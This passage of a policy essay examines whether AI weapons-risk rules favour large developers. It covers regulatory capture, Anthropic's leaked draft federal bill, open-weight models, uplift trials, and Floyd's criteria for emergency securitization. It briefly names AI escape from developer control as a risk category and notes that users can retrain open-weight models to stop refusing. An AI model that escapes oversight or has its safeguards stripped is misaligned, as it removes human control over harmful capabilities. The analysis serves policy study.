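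A defender of the current priorities can answer that a pandemic could kill far more people. With invented numbers, a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic attack that kills 10 million people means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-five chance of a chemical attack that kills 200 means 40. On these figures, pandemics deserve most of the attention even though the chemical attack is 200 times as likely. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and a company that has already built tests for biology can add some for chemistry at modest cost. Hersman and Nelson can therefore make a good case for chemical tests without showing that chemical attacks are the greater danger.

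Their proposal would widen the weapons frame, so it offers little to people who want more work on discrimination or labour abuse. But they do identify a gap in the new state laws. If a chatbot gave someone expert help with a truck bomb that killed 60 people, federal criminal law would treat the bomb as a weapon of mass destruction. The weapons clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws wouldn't cover the chatbot's help, because they don't list conventional explosives.

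## Do large AI developers gain from the weapons frame?

Anthropic warned senators about AI-assisted biological weapons in 2023, supported California's law on catastrophic risk in 2025 and circulated its own federal bill in 2026. Some critics think large AI companies like rules about weapons because they can afford to follow them and smaller rivals can't. Others suspect the companies offer narrow rules about rare disasters to avoid stricter ones.

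### Capture, incumbent advantage and agreement

Both suspicions are versions of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) limits the term to cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns the rules, or how officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. People often use it more loosely, for any rule that suits an industry.

To prove capture on this definition, a researcher has to give an account of the public interest that others could refute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The researcher also has to show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, not just that it had a motive or profited.

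Incumbent advantage is the benefit that established firms get from a rule that is harder on newer or smaller rivals, whether or not anyone intended it. In the American textile industry, large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid for the equipment to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have lasted because laws are hard to change or because the public supported it. The large firms may well have had an advantage, but that doesn't prove they had captured the regulator.

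Firms and regulators may also want the same thing. Airlines and aviation officials both want to prevent crashes, and an AI company may want AI models tested for biological weapons skills because its staff fear a pandemic.

Capture can weaken regulation as well as strengthen it. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening kind corrosive capture, and one method they describe is pre-emption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised.

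### How the weapons frame could favour large developers

The argument that large developers benefit starts with their role in producing evidence. They can test their models before anyone else, and they supplied some of the first warnings about biological risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the outcome. Academics are not fully independent either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

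This premise is largely true, but a conflict of interest doesn't make evidence false. It is also unclear which way the companies' interests would push them. A company that tells senators its product might help a terrorist could frighten customers, or it could impress them with the product's power.

The companies also help write the tests, as Anthropic did with the NNSA and Scale AI did with CAISI. A developer could steer testers towards dangers that its own safeguards handle well. Regulators without their own specialists would find this hard to notice, and von Knebel points out that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. None of this shows that a company has distorted a weapons test.

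Large companies have better contacts too, and three of them saw a draft of the White House's testing framework. A start-up may have no staff with security clearances and no contacts at the NSA. This difference in access is probably the clearest evidence of incumbent advantage, an advantage that could arise even if every official wanted to be fair. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

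A weapons test costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so requiring one would take a larger share of a small developer's budget. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm supports a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI and adds that sincere campaigners can help such firms without meaning to. It calls these campaigners "Baptists", after an old observation that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Here, the Baptist would be a biologist who fears a pandemic, and the bootlegger would be a company that already has a large testing team.

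*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes the result as a market in which an established company's safety apparatus has become a legal condition for releasing a model. If the four premises are right, large developers have the motive and the opportunity to shape the rules in their favor. To prove capture, critics would still need to show that the companies did so and that the public was worse off.

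### What policy experts reported

The most direct evidence comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They spoke to experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which policy outcomes AI companies wanted and how the companies tried to get them.

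| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Hosting a workshop on which AI risks matter most | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics | Funding laboratories or providing computing power | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding facts about how a model works | 9 |
| Status | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts | 7 |
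| Influence on the media | Shaping news coverage that policymakers read | 7 |

Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, and the majority worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist at a think tank, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought companies weren't yet seeking such barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies to the largest developers.

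The interviews also suggest that security language doesn't always lead to regulation. Companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. A company can therefore appeal to fear of a foreign rival to resist tests that the risk of terrorism might justify.

Wei and colleagues interviewed a small sample of experts before most of the laws and disputes of 2025 and 2026, and asked about AI policy in general, not about weapons. How often experts mention a channel also doesn't show how well it works. A newer study from the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* project goes further and maps how large AI companies control the narrative about regulation. Wei and colleagues were more careful, warning that it can be premature to call a policy captured while people are still arguing about what it should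 be.

### The same test for three companies

The design of a rule matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one version of a rule requires every developer to spend $10 million a year testing its models for weapons skills. A second version exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must test | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
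|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $40 million | 25% | 0% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Large | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the threshold, the rule could put the small company out of business while barely affecting the large one. The threshold removes that advantage because the small company pays nothing. The medium company is now at a disadvantage, since it pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. The threshold also creates an awkward jump in spending, because a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million earns $2 million more but then has to spend $10 million on tests.

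Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up that trains such models would be covered if it had $40 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget. Testing would cost it a quarter of its revenue but less than 1 percent of its research budget, so its investors could probably bear the expense.

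A well-chosen threshold therefore addresses most of the concern about cost, but less of the concern about contacts and delay. A company that outgrows the exemption may have to wait for clearances and an evaluator while its larger competitors are already selling tested models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Business Today, evaluators registered with the department would assess each developer periodically and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

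| Clause | What developers gain | What the public gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| The government may block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from its developer's control | Fewer grounds for losing a product | Gains protection from officials who stretch a safety law, but can't use this power against fraud or chemical weapons |
| The risk must be imminent and exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No shutdown over smaller or slower harms | Keeps useful models when the danger is minor, but has to tolerate some serious harm |
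| Only the Commerce Department may act, and only with a federal judge's approval | Time, and a chance to reply | Gains protection from political abuse, but may wait longer for help |
| Developers may pay their evaluators if the fee doesn't depend on the result | A reviewer with a reason to stay on good terms | Gains outside scrutiny that is not fully independent |
| Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | One set of duties | Loses wherever a state's rule is stricter |

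Anthropic's draft bill takes its threshold for harm from California's SB 53, which uses it to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for and publish information about. The draft instead uses it to limit when the government may stop a model. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which risks belong in a safety plan, but it is harder to defend as a condition for intervening. Officials couldn't use the bill to block a model even if they had good evidence that it was about to help someone kill 20 people.

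Anthropic described the draft as a version of its June framework, but the reported text is narrower on several points. The framework included a fourth risk, AI systems that automate research and so make the other dangers worse. It listed options that would let an agency seek a ban on further releases if a developer skipped its evaluations, or impose a temporary restriction before a court had ruled. Anthropic had also suggested pooled funding and, in some cases, assigning evaluators at random to stop companies choosing lenient ones, whereas the reported draft lets developers pay their evaluators directly. The framework presented many of these measures only as possibilities, so leaving them out didn't break a promise, but most of the omissions favour developers.

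The draft's clause on state law is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Large developers would gain most from the override, because the main duties in state laws on catastrophic risk fall on them. The draft isn't unusual in overriding state laws, though. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the Act would displace.

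Advocates of AI safety reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic feared officials using the rules against it more than officials being unable to enforce them. The same post quotes a milder view from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. He thought the draft gave the government too little power to write detailed rules or order an emergency shutdown, but had better provisions on auditors' access to information. He allowed that weaker emergency powers might be sensible if one didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

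Anthropic had good reason to distrust the government, which had suspended two of its models in June. Its motives are still hard to determine, because either a company worried about political abuse or one that simply wanted weaker oversight could have written the clause requiring a judge.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices and that the bill left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also limit regulation. He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and rules on developers' ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise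 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned changes four days after the leak.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a private draft can't be capture, because it hasn't changed any policy. But the draft is strong evidence that a developer tried to write the rules that would govern it. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If Congress passed the reported text, the override clause would be the best place to look for corrosive capture. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws that elected officials have passed. There is no federal law on frontier models to use for this, but a federal rule weaker than the Illinois audit requirement would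 depart from what one elected legislature had decided.

### Evidence that developers haven't captured policy

California's Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, is evidence against the view that large developers want strict weapons rules to keep rivals out. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups had little to fear from it. It would have required developers of those models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Its definition of critical harm began with mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

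OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California AI bill. Anthropic gave it cautious support after helping to shape amendments, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he wasn't certain. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a rule based on model size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

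The industry's opposition is good evidence against the entry-barrier version of capture, but it is compatible with the corrosive version, in which companies fight to keep regulation weak. The same division appeared over SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reports that AI companies opposed even this milder bill, while Anthropic supported it, saying it would formalise what leading developers already did. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described a selfish reason for such support, which is that a company that turns its existing practices into law avoids new costs and makes its competitors spend money to catch up.

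That may be part of Anthropic's reasoning, but a law can be useful even if its supporters already obey it, because it stops them from giving up the practice later. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for sparing smaller companies, which suggests that it isn't trying to crush them. Large developers still disagree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's own plan for a federal law as building on recent and pending state laws.

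The government's treatment of Anthropic is further evidence against a general theory of capture. A company that controlled its regulators would not have lost its Pentagon business in February and access to its best models in June. This evidence is limited, because rivals can gain from one developer's losses, and officials may defer to one company while punishing another. The White House accord, which lets six companies choose their own auditors, fits corrosive capture better than any weapons test does. But Trump's dislike of regulation may explain the accord's terms without any pressure from the industry.

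Large developers probably gain influence from the weapons frame, and some advantage over rivals that lack clearances and contacts. But nobody has shown that they used that influence to turn policy against the public interest. The record gives more reason to worry about weak rules than about overly strict ones.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their developers publish the model file for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model can filter dangerous answers, ban a suspicious user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer gives up that control, since users can run the file on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing. A legal duty to keep safeguards in place would cost a closed developer money but would be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. A revenue threshold would exempt only smaller companies, so large open-weight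 developers would still face a duty they could not meet.

Supporters of restrictions can argue that downloadable models are more dangerous than closed ones. If a downloadable model gave novices substantial help with a virus, that help would stay available for years. The benefit to closed developers doesn't count against a restriction. Few people would call a law against sending live smallpox samples by post regulatory capture, even though it would favour laboratories that keep theirs locked up.

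Opponents reply that open weights have large benefits and that the restrictions might not work. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can study the model without its developer's permission, which matters more when government testers keep their results secret. Cheap open models also limit what closed developers can charge. If only the United States restricted open models, a terrorist could download a Chinese one instead, so Americans would lose a source of competition and gain little safety.

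Both sides include companies with money at stake. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, because the companies making them would benefit from less regulation.

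Anthropic's June framework doesn't mention a ban on open weights, but open-weight developers would have trouble meeting some of its duties. Covered developers would have to protect their model weights from theft, and in extreme cases the government could require them to restrict access to a model already in use. An open-weight developer could argue that a file it has chosen to publish can't be stolen, but it couldn't obey an order to restrict access. Small open-weight developers would fall below the revenue threshold and be exempt, whatever their models could do. The exemption protects competition but leaves a gap in protection against weapons, because a virus made with a small company's model would be just as dangerous. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. That could close the gap, but it might also impose costs on small companies that the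 revenue threshold would spare them.

A fairer rule would test open and closed models the same way before release, but with the open models' safeguards removed, because users can remove them anyway. Officials would restrict an open model only if it offered substantially more help with weapons than models people could already download, and the government would pay for small developers' tests. Closed developers would still benefit, since they could sell access to a model comparable to one that an open-weight rival had to withhold. This would give incumbents an advantage, but it wouldn't be regulatory capture as long as the evidence came from testers who didn't depend on the closed developers for money or information.

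## When would the security treatment be justified?

Most people accept that a government may sometimes act first and explain later, for example when a deadly disease is spreading. It is harder to say in advance which dangers justify this. Wæver wanted to keep most issues out of security politics and distrusted general rules for finding the exceptions. Floyd thinks scholars and officials need such rules, because otherwise they judge each case by instinct.

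### Wæver's presumption and Floyd's criteria

Wæver developed his ideas while studying Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments in the East could call almost any dissent, or any contact with Western groups, a threat to the state and suppress it. Western politicians who wanted change had to make those governments feel secure enough to treat dissent and such contact as ordinary politics. Wæver described the aim as "less security, more politics!" He believed people in power could always use the security label for selfish purposes because they decide when it applies.

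He was also reluctant to call environmental damage a security issue, partly because most of it is unintentional, while security policy grew out of contests between opponents who mean each other harm. By that reasoning, a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus is a better candidate for security treatment than a model that escapes by accident.

Wæver allowed exceptions. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) quotes his view that responsible people will occasionally securitize an issue "in order to block the worst". But he thought every political situation was unique, so they could not use a set of universal principles to decide when to do so.

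In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd tried to write a set of criteria for when securitization is justified. She adapted them from just war theory, the centuries-old thinking about when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight. She wanted to make securitization rarer and less destructive. Unlike the Copenhagen scholars, she has to ask whether a threat is real, because she thinks only a real threat can justify breaking the usual rules. Floyd lists eleven criteria in *Symposium introduction*.

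| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective threat, probable enough, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under protection is human beings, or something that serves basic human needs |
| Starting | Right intention | Officials sincerely mean to protect what they say they are protecting |
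| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only the good of meeting this threat counts |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives |
| Conducting | Proportionality | The measures deal only with this threat |
| Conducting | Necessity | The measures are effective and aim to do the least overall harm |
| Conducting | Discrimination | Officials respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
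| Ending | Timing | Officials stop once the threat is gone, or immediately if the securitization was unjust |
| Ending | Action | Officials end the security language and measures, ideally with a public announcement |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Officials repair the damage so that the issue doesn't flare up again |

An official who meets the first five criteria may securitize an issue but doesn't have to. In the later *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that securitizing becomes a duty only as a last resort. Public approval is not one of the criteria, so a measure's popularity doesn't determine whether it is just.

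The 2019 theory covers only exceptional measures, which most reasonable people would normally reject because of the harm they do or risk. It therefore doesn't apply to voluntary tests of AI models. Two of Floyd's critics, Paul Roe and Fiona de Londras, object that routine security management can also do harm, and Floyd agrees that it needs its own ethics.

A suitable test case is therefore an order that immediately withdraws a frontier model, based on secret evidence, because the model could help people make biological weapons. The US government has issued no such order. Its suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 came closest, but that dispute was about hacking.

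### Is the biological threat real enough?

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that modelled the work of building a virus, and let only some of them use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

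These numbers are too small to settle much. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made participants 1.4 times as successful on each task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made them about a quarter less successful or more than twice as successful. The result is good evidence against a huge effect from the models they used, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Those models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

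AI helped beginners far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, perhaps because a chatbot can correct someone's analysis but can't do the physical work for them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 57 participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which date from around mid-2025, as did the models in the laboratory study, so the age of the models probably doesn't explain the difference.

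The same review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. A failed biology student with a grudge is a more plausible attacker than someone who has never been in a laboratory, and a trial of novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help such a student.

Developers' own results have become more worrying. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials since 2023. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. It reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. In September 2026 the company said Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones.

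Anthropic's finding on Opus 5.5 is a reason for strong safeguards, since known weapons have killed people and a model can be dangerous without inventing new ones. But a company's conclusion that a model has reached its threshold is a judgement about capability. It isn't evidence that a novice has made a weapon with the model's help, or an estimate of how likely anyone is to try.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how weak a developer's evidence can be. Beam's developer ran a small trial of whether the model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial covered one virus, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. The developer acknowledges these limits and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. Even a clear result would have shown only whether Beam gave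 more help than Kimi K3, which might itself be too dangerous.

Outsiders have checked little of this. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, kept the investigators from knowing who had AI, and had independent judges assess the results, which makes their findings the most trustworthy of the group. The developers themselves drew the conclusions about Opus 5.5 and Beam, and the public can't compare those conclusions with CAISI's findings because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on models.

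On this evidence, the biological threat is real, but the public record doesn't yet show that it is probable enough to justify an emergency order against a particular model. A trial with current models could change that, especially if the models helped people with some biology training do much better in the lab and outsiders confirmed the result. Secret evidence might already justify an order, but officials would need to show it to a judge.

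Nathalie Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, objects that nobody can determine so neatly whether a threat is real, because capabilities and intentions are both uncertain. Floyd can partly answer this. She uses the evidence available at the time to judge whether securitization has better prospects than the alternatives, so an official who acts reasonably and turns out to be wrong hasn't necessarily acted unjustly. But her phrase "sufficiently high probability" leaves officials a lot of room to choose whatever level of probability is convenient, as Wæver feared.

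### Protecting what, and why?

The just-referent criterion is easy to meet if officials want to protect people from a pandemic. Floyd regards human beings as valuable in themselves and states as valuable only because they meet people's basic needs. States must also respect the needs of outsiders. An order meant to preserve American companies' lead over Chinese ones would therefore fail the criterion, even if officials called that lead essential to national security. The two aims are easily mixed, as in NIST's budget request, which puts technological dominance ahead of biological threats.

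Sincerity is harder to check, because officials with a bad motive will usually claim a good one. One practical test is whether they would do the same to a company they liked. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic fails this test, since a judge found that the government had punished the company for its criticism. The motive for the June suspension is uncertain.

### A break-even calculation

It would be reckless to wait for proof when an attack could kill a million people. Even if the probability of an attack is unknown, one can calculate how high it would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. This break-even probability is the measure's yearly cost divided by the product of the harm an attack would do and the share of attacks the measure would prevent.

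In an example with invented figures, a security measure costs $2 billion a year in delays, staff and lost use of AI models. Each death counts as a $10 million loss, roughly the value American regulators use when weighing safety rules.

| Deaths in one attack | Break-even yearly chance if the measure prevents 25% of attacks | Break-even yearly chance if it prevents 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | It can't break even |
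| 1 million | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| 100 million | 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

With this method, people who disagree about the probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the threshold. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a million-death attack is 1 in 500 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 should both support a measure that prevents a quarter of attacks and reject one that prevents only 1 percent. A measure's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of an attack, and researchers can study effectiveness more easily, for example by hiring people to attack a model's safeguards.

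One objection is that a large enough disaster can justify almost any measure. If the attack could kill all eight billion people, the measure that prevents a quarter of attacks would break even at a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. Nobody can tell a probability that low from one a thousand times lower. A measure costing $2 trillion a year would break even at 1 in 10,000, so a government could defend shutting down much of the AI industry based on a guess.

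The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the same arithmetic can also be used to argue against the measure. Withdrawing a model might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic. A president might use emergency powers over AI to silence political opponents. If critics of the measure can also assign tiny probabilities and enormous harms to these outcomes, the calculation can produce any answer. It is useful only when there is some evidence for the numbers on both sides.

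Floyd's criteria limit this kind of reasoning in two ways. The threat has to be probable enough before anyone weighs costs and benefits, so the size of a disaster can't make up for a lack of evidence that it might happen. Officials also have to compare securitization with less harmful alternatives, not only with doing nothing.

That comparison can change the answer substantially. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordinary safety rules would prevent 20 percent of attacks for $500 million a year, and that full security treatment would raise that to 25 percent for another $1.5 billion a year. If an attack would kill a million people, the ordinary rules are worth their cost when the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 4,000, but the added security is worth its cost only when that chance is above about 1 in 330. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures should support the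 ordinary rules and oppose the security treatment.

### How to conduct an emergency and end it

Even a justified order could be badly designed. To satisfy Floyd's conduct criteria, an order about biological weapons should require the developer to block dangerous biological help if it can do so reliably, and to withdraw the whole model only if it can't. Programmers should not lose access because a few users might ask about viruses. The order would also do little good if people could download an equally capable model elsewhere. In that case, officials should focus on screening purchases of synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals.

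The human-rights criterion constrains AI policy less than it seems to. *The Morality of Security* includes the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention among the core rights officials must respect. Suspending a chatbot violates none of these. Officials could satisfy the criterion and still treat foreign users unfairly or read large numbers of private conversations, so a legislature would need to add stricter limits.

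Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would have time to work through a list of principles during a scare, and points out that they often deny they are securitizing anything. Floyd replies that there is usually some time. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the start of the legal lockdown. Loader is probably right about how officials behave under pressure, but Congress could deal with much of the problem by writing the criteria into law before an emergency. A commerce secretary would then have to state the threat, the evidence and the alternatives in the order itself.

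An AI emergency is hard to end because the threat may never go away. Police can end a bomb plot by arresting the plotters, but a model that can help with weapons keeps that ability, and other models will soon match it. If officials are allowed to keep emergency measures until the danger disappears, they might never lift them. It makes more sense to end the emergency once ordinary rules can handle the danger, even if some danger remains.

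### Two alternatives to full security handling

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend handling AI through conventional policymaking wherever possible, because they think managing risks produces more lasting and cooperative policy than identifying threats. The usual models are the regulation of aircraft and medicines. A manufacturer must show that a product is safe enough before selling it, a civilian regulator checks the evidence under published rules, and both keep watching for problems afterwards.

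Ordinary regulators can also act quickly without calling a product a weapon. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, and hold the hearing afterwards.

Airlines became safe largely because investigators learned from accidents. The 737 MAX, for example, was grounded only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue that this approach may fail for AI, because the first accident could be irreversible or global. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with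 a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, much as Beam's developer did with Kimi K3, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. The scores cover only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Still, a regulator couldn't adopt these policies as rules without setting the acceptable level of risk itself, as aviation regulators do.

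Civilian experts may also pay too little attention to deliberate misuse. When leading biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms, they chose not to address its possible use in weapons, as Kelle and Dando recount. An AI regulator would need some staff who think like attackers.

The other alternative is to split the work, so that a civilian regulator runs an open process and only dangerous details are secret. The United States already does something similar in aviation. Investigators publish detailed crash reports, while the government restricts information on how airport screening works. For AI, the regulator would publish its rules, decisions and main test results. Specialists with security clearances would handle the weapons questions and answers.

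Developers can apply the same idea to what a model tells its users. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of whether models refuse to provide specific kinds of dangerous biological information. A model that refuses only a narrow list of topics can still help a medical student, unlike one that refuses to discuss viruses. The weakness of any split is that someone has to decide what to restrict, and harmless facts may become dangerous in combination. Officials who are unsure will tend to classify too much, because people may blame them for a leak but rarely for excessive caution.

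| | Full security handling | Ordinary safety regulation | Split approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president or a security agency | A civilian regulator | A civilian regulator, with advice from cleared specialists |
| What is secret | The evidence, and often the reasons | Mainly trade secrets | Weapons details and unfixed weaknesses |
| Where it works best | An attack seems close and officials can still prevent it | Harms are measurable and mistakes are survivable | The danger depends on a limited body of information |
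| What triggers a return to normal politics | The order lapses after a few days unless a judge extends it, and ends sooner if the developer fixes the problem | Most of it is already normal politics, but any emergency suspension ends when the product meets published conditions | Officials release a detail once it is widely known or good defences have made it harmless |

The split approach is currently the best of the three for biological weapons. It responds to the evidence on uplift without assuming an attack is near, and it would let outsiders find many of the mistakes that full secrecy hides. Full security handling should be available for a specific model and a specific danger, for a few days at a time. Ordinary regulation is enough for AI risks that don't depend on secret knowledge, such as faulty medical advice.

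Officials could also stop talking about a threat without returning it to normal politics. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* describes cases in which one threat replaces another, and cases in which an issue drops out of public debate. Trump's June order, which replaced CBRN weapons with hacking as the main concern, resembles the first case. A biological emergency could fade from speeches while the secret tests and special powers continued. The triggers should therefore be dates and published conditions that a court can enforce, so that ending the emergency doesn't depend on officials deciding they no longer need it.
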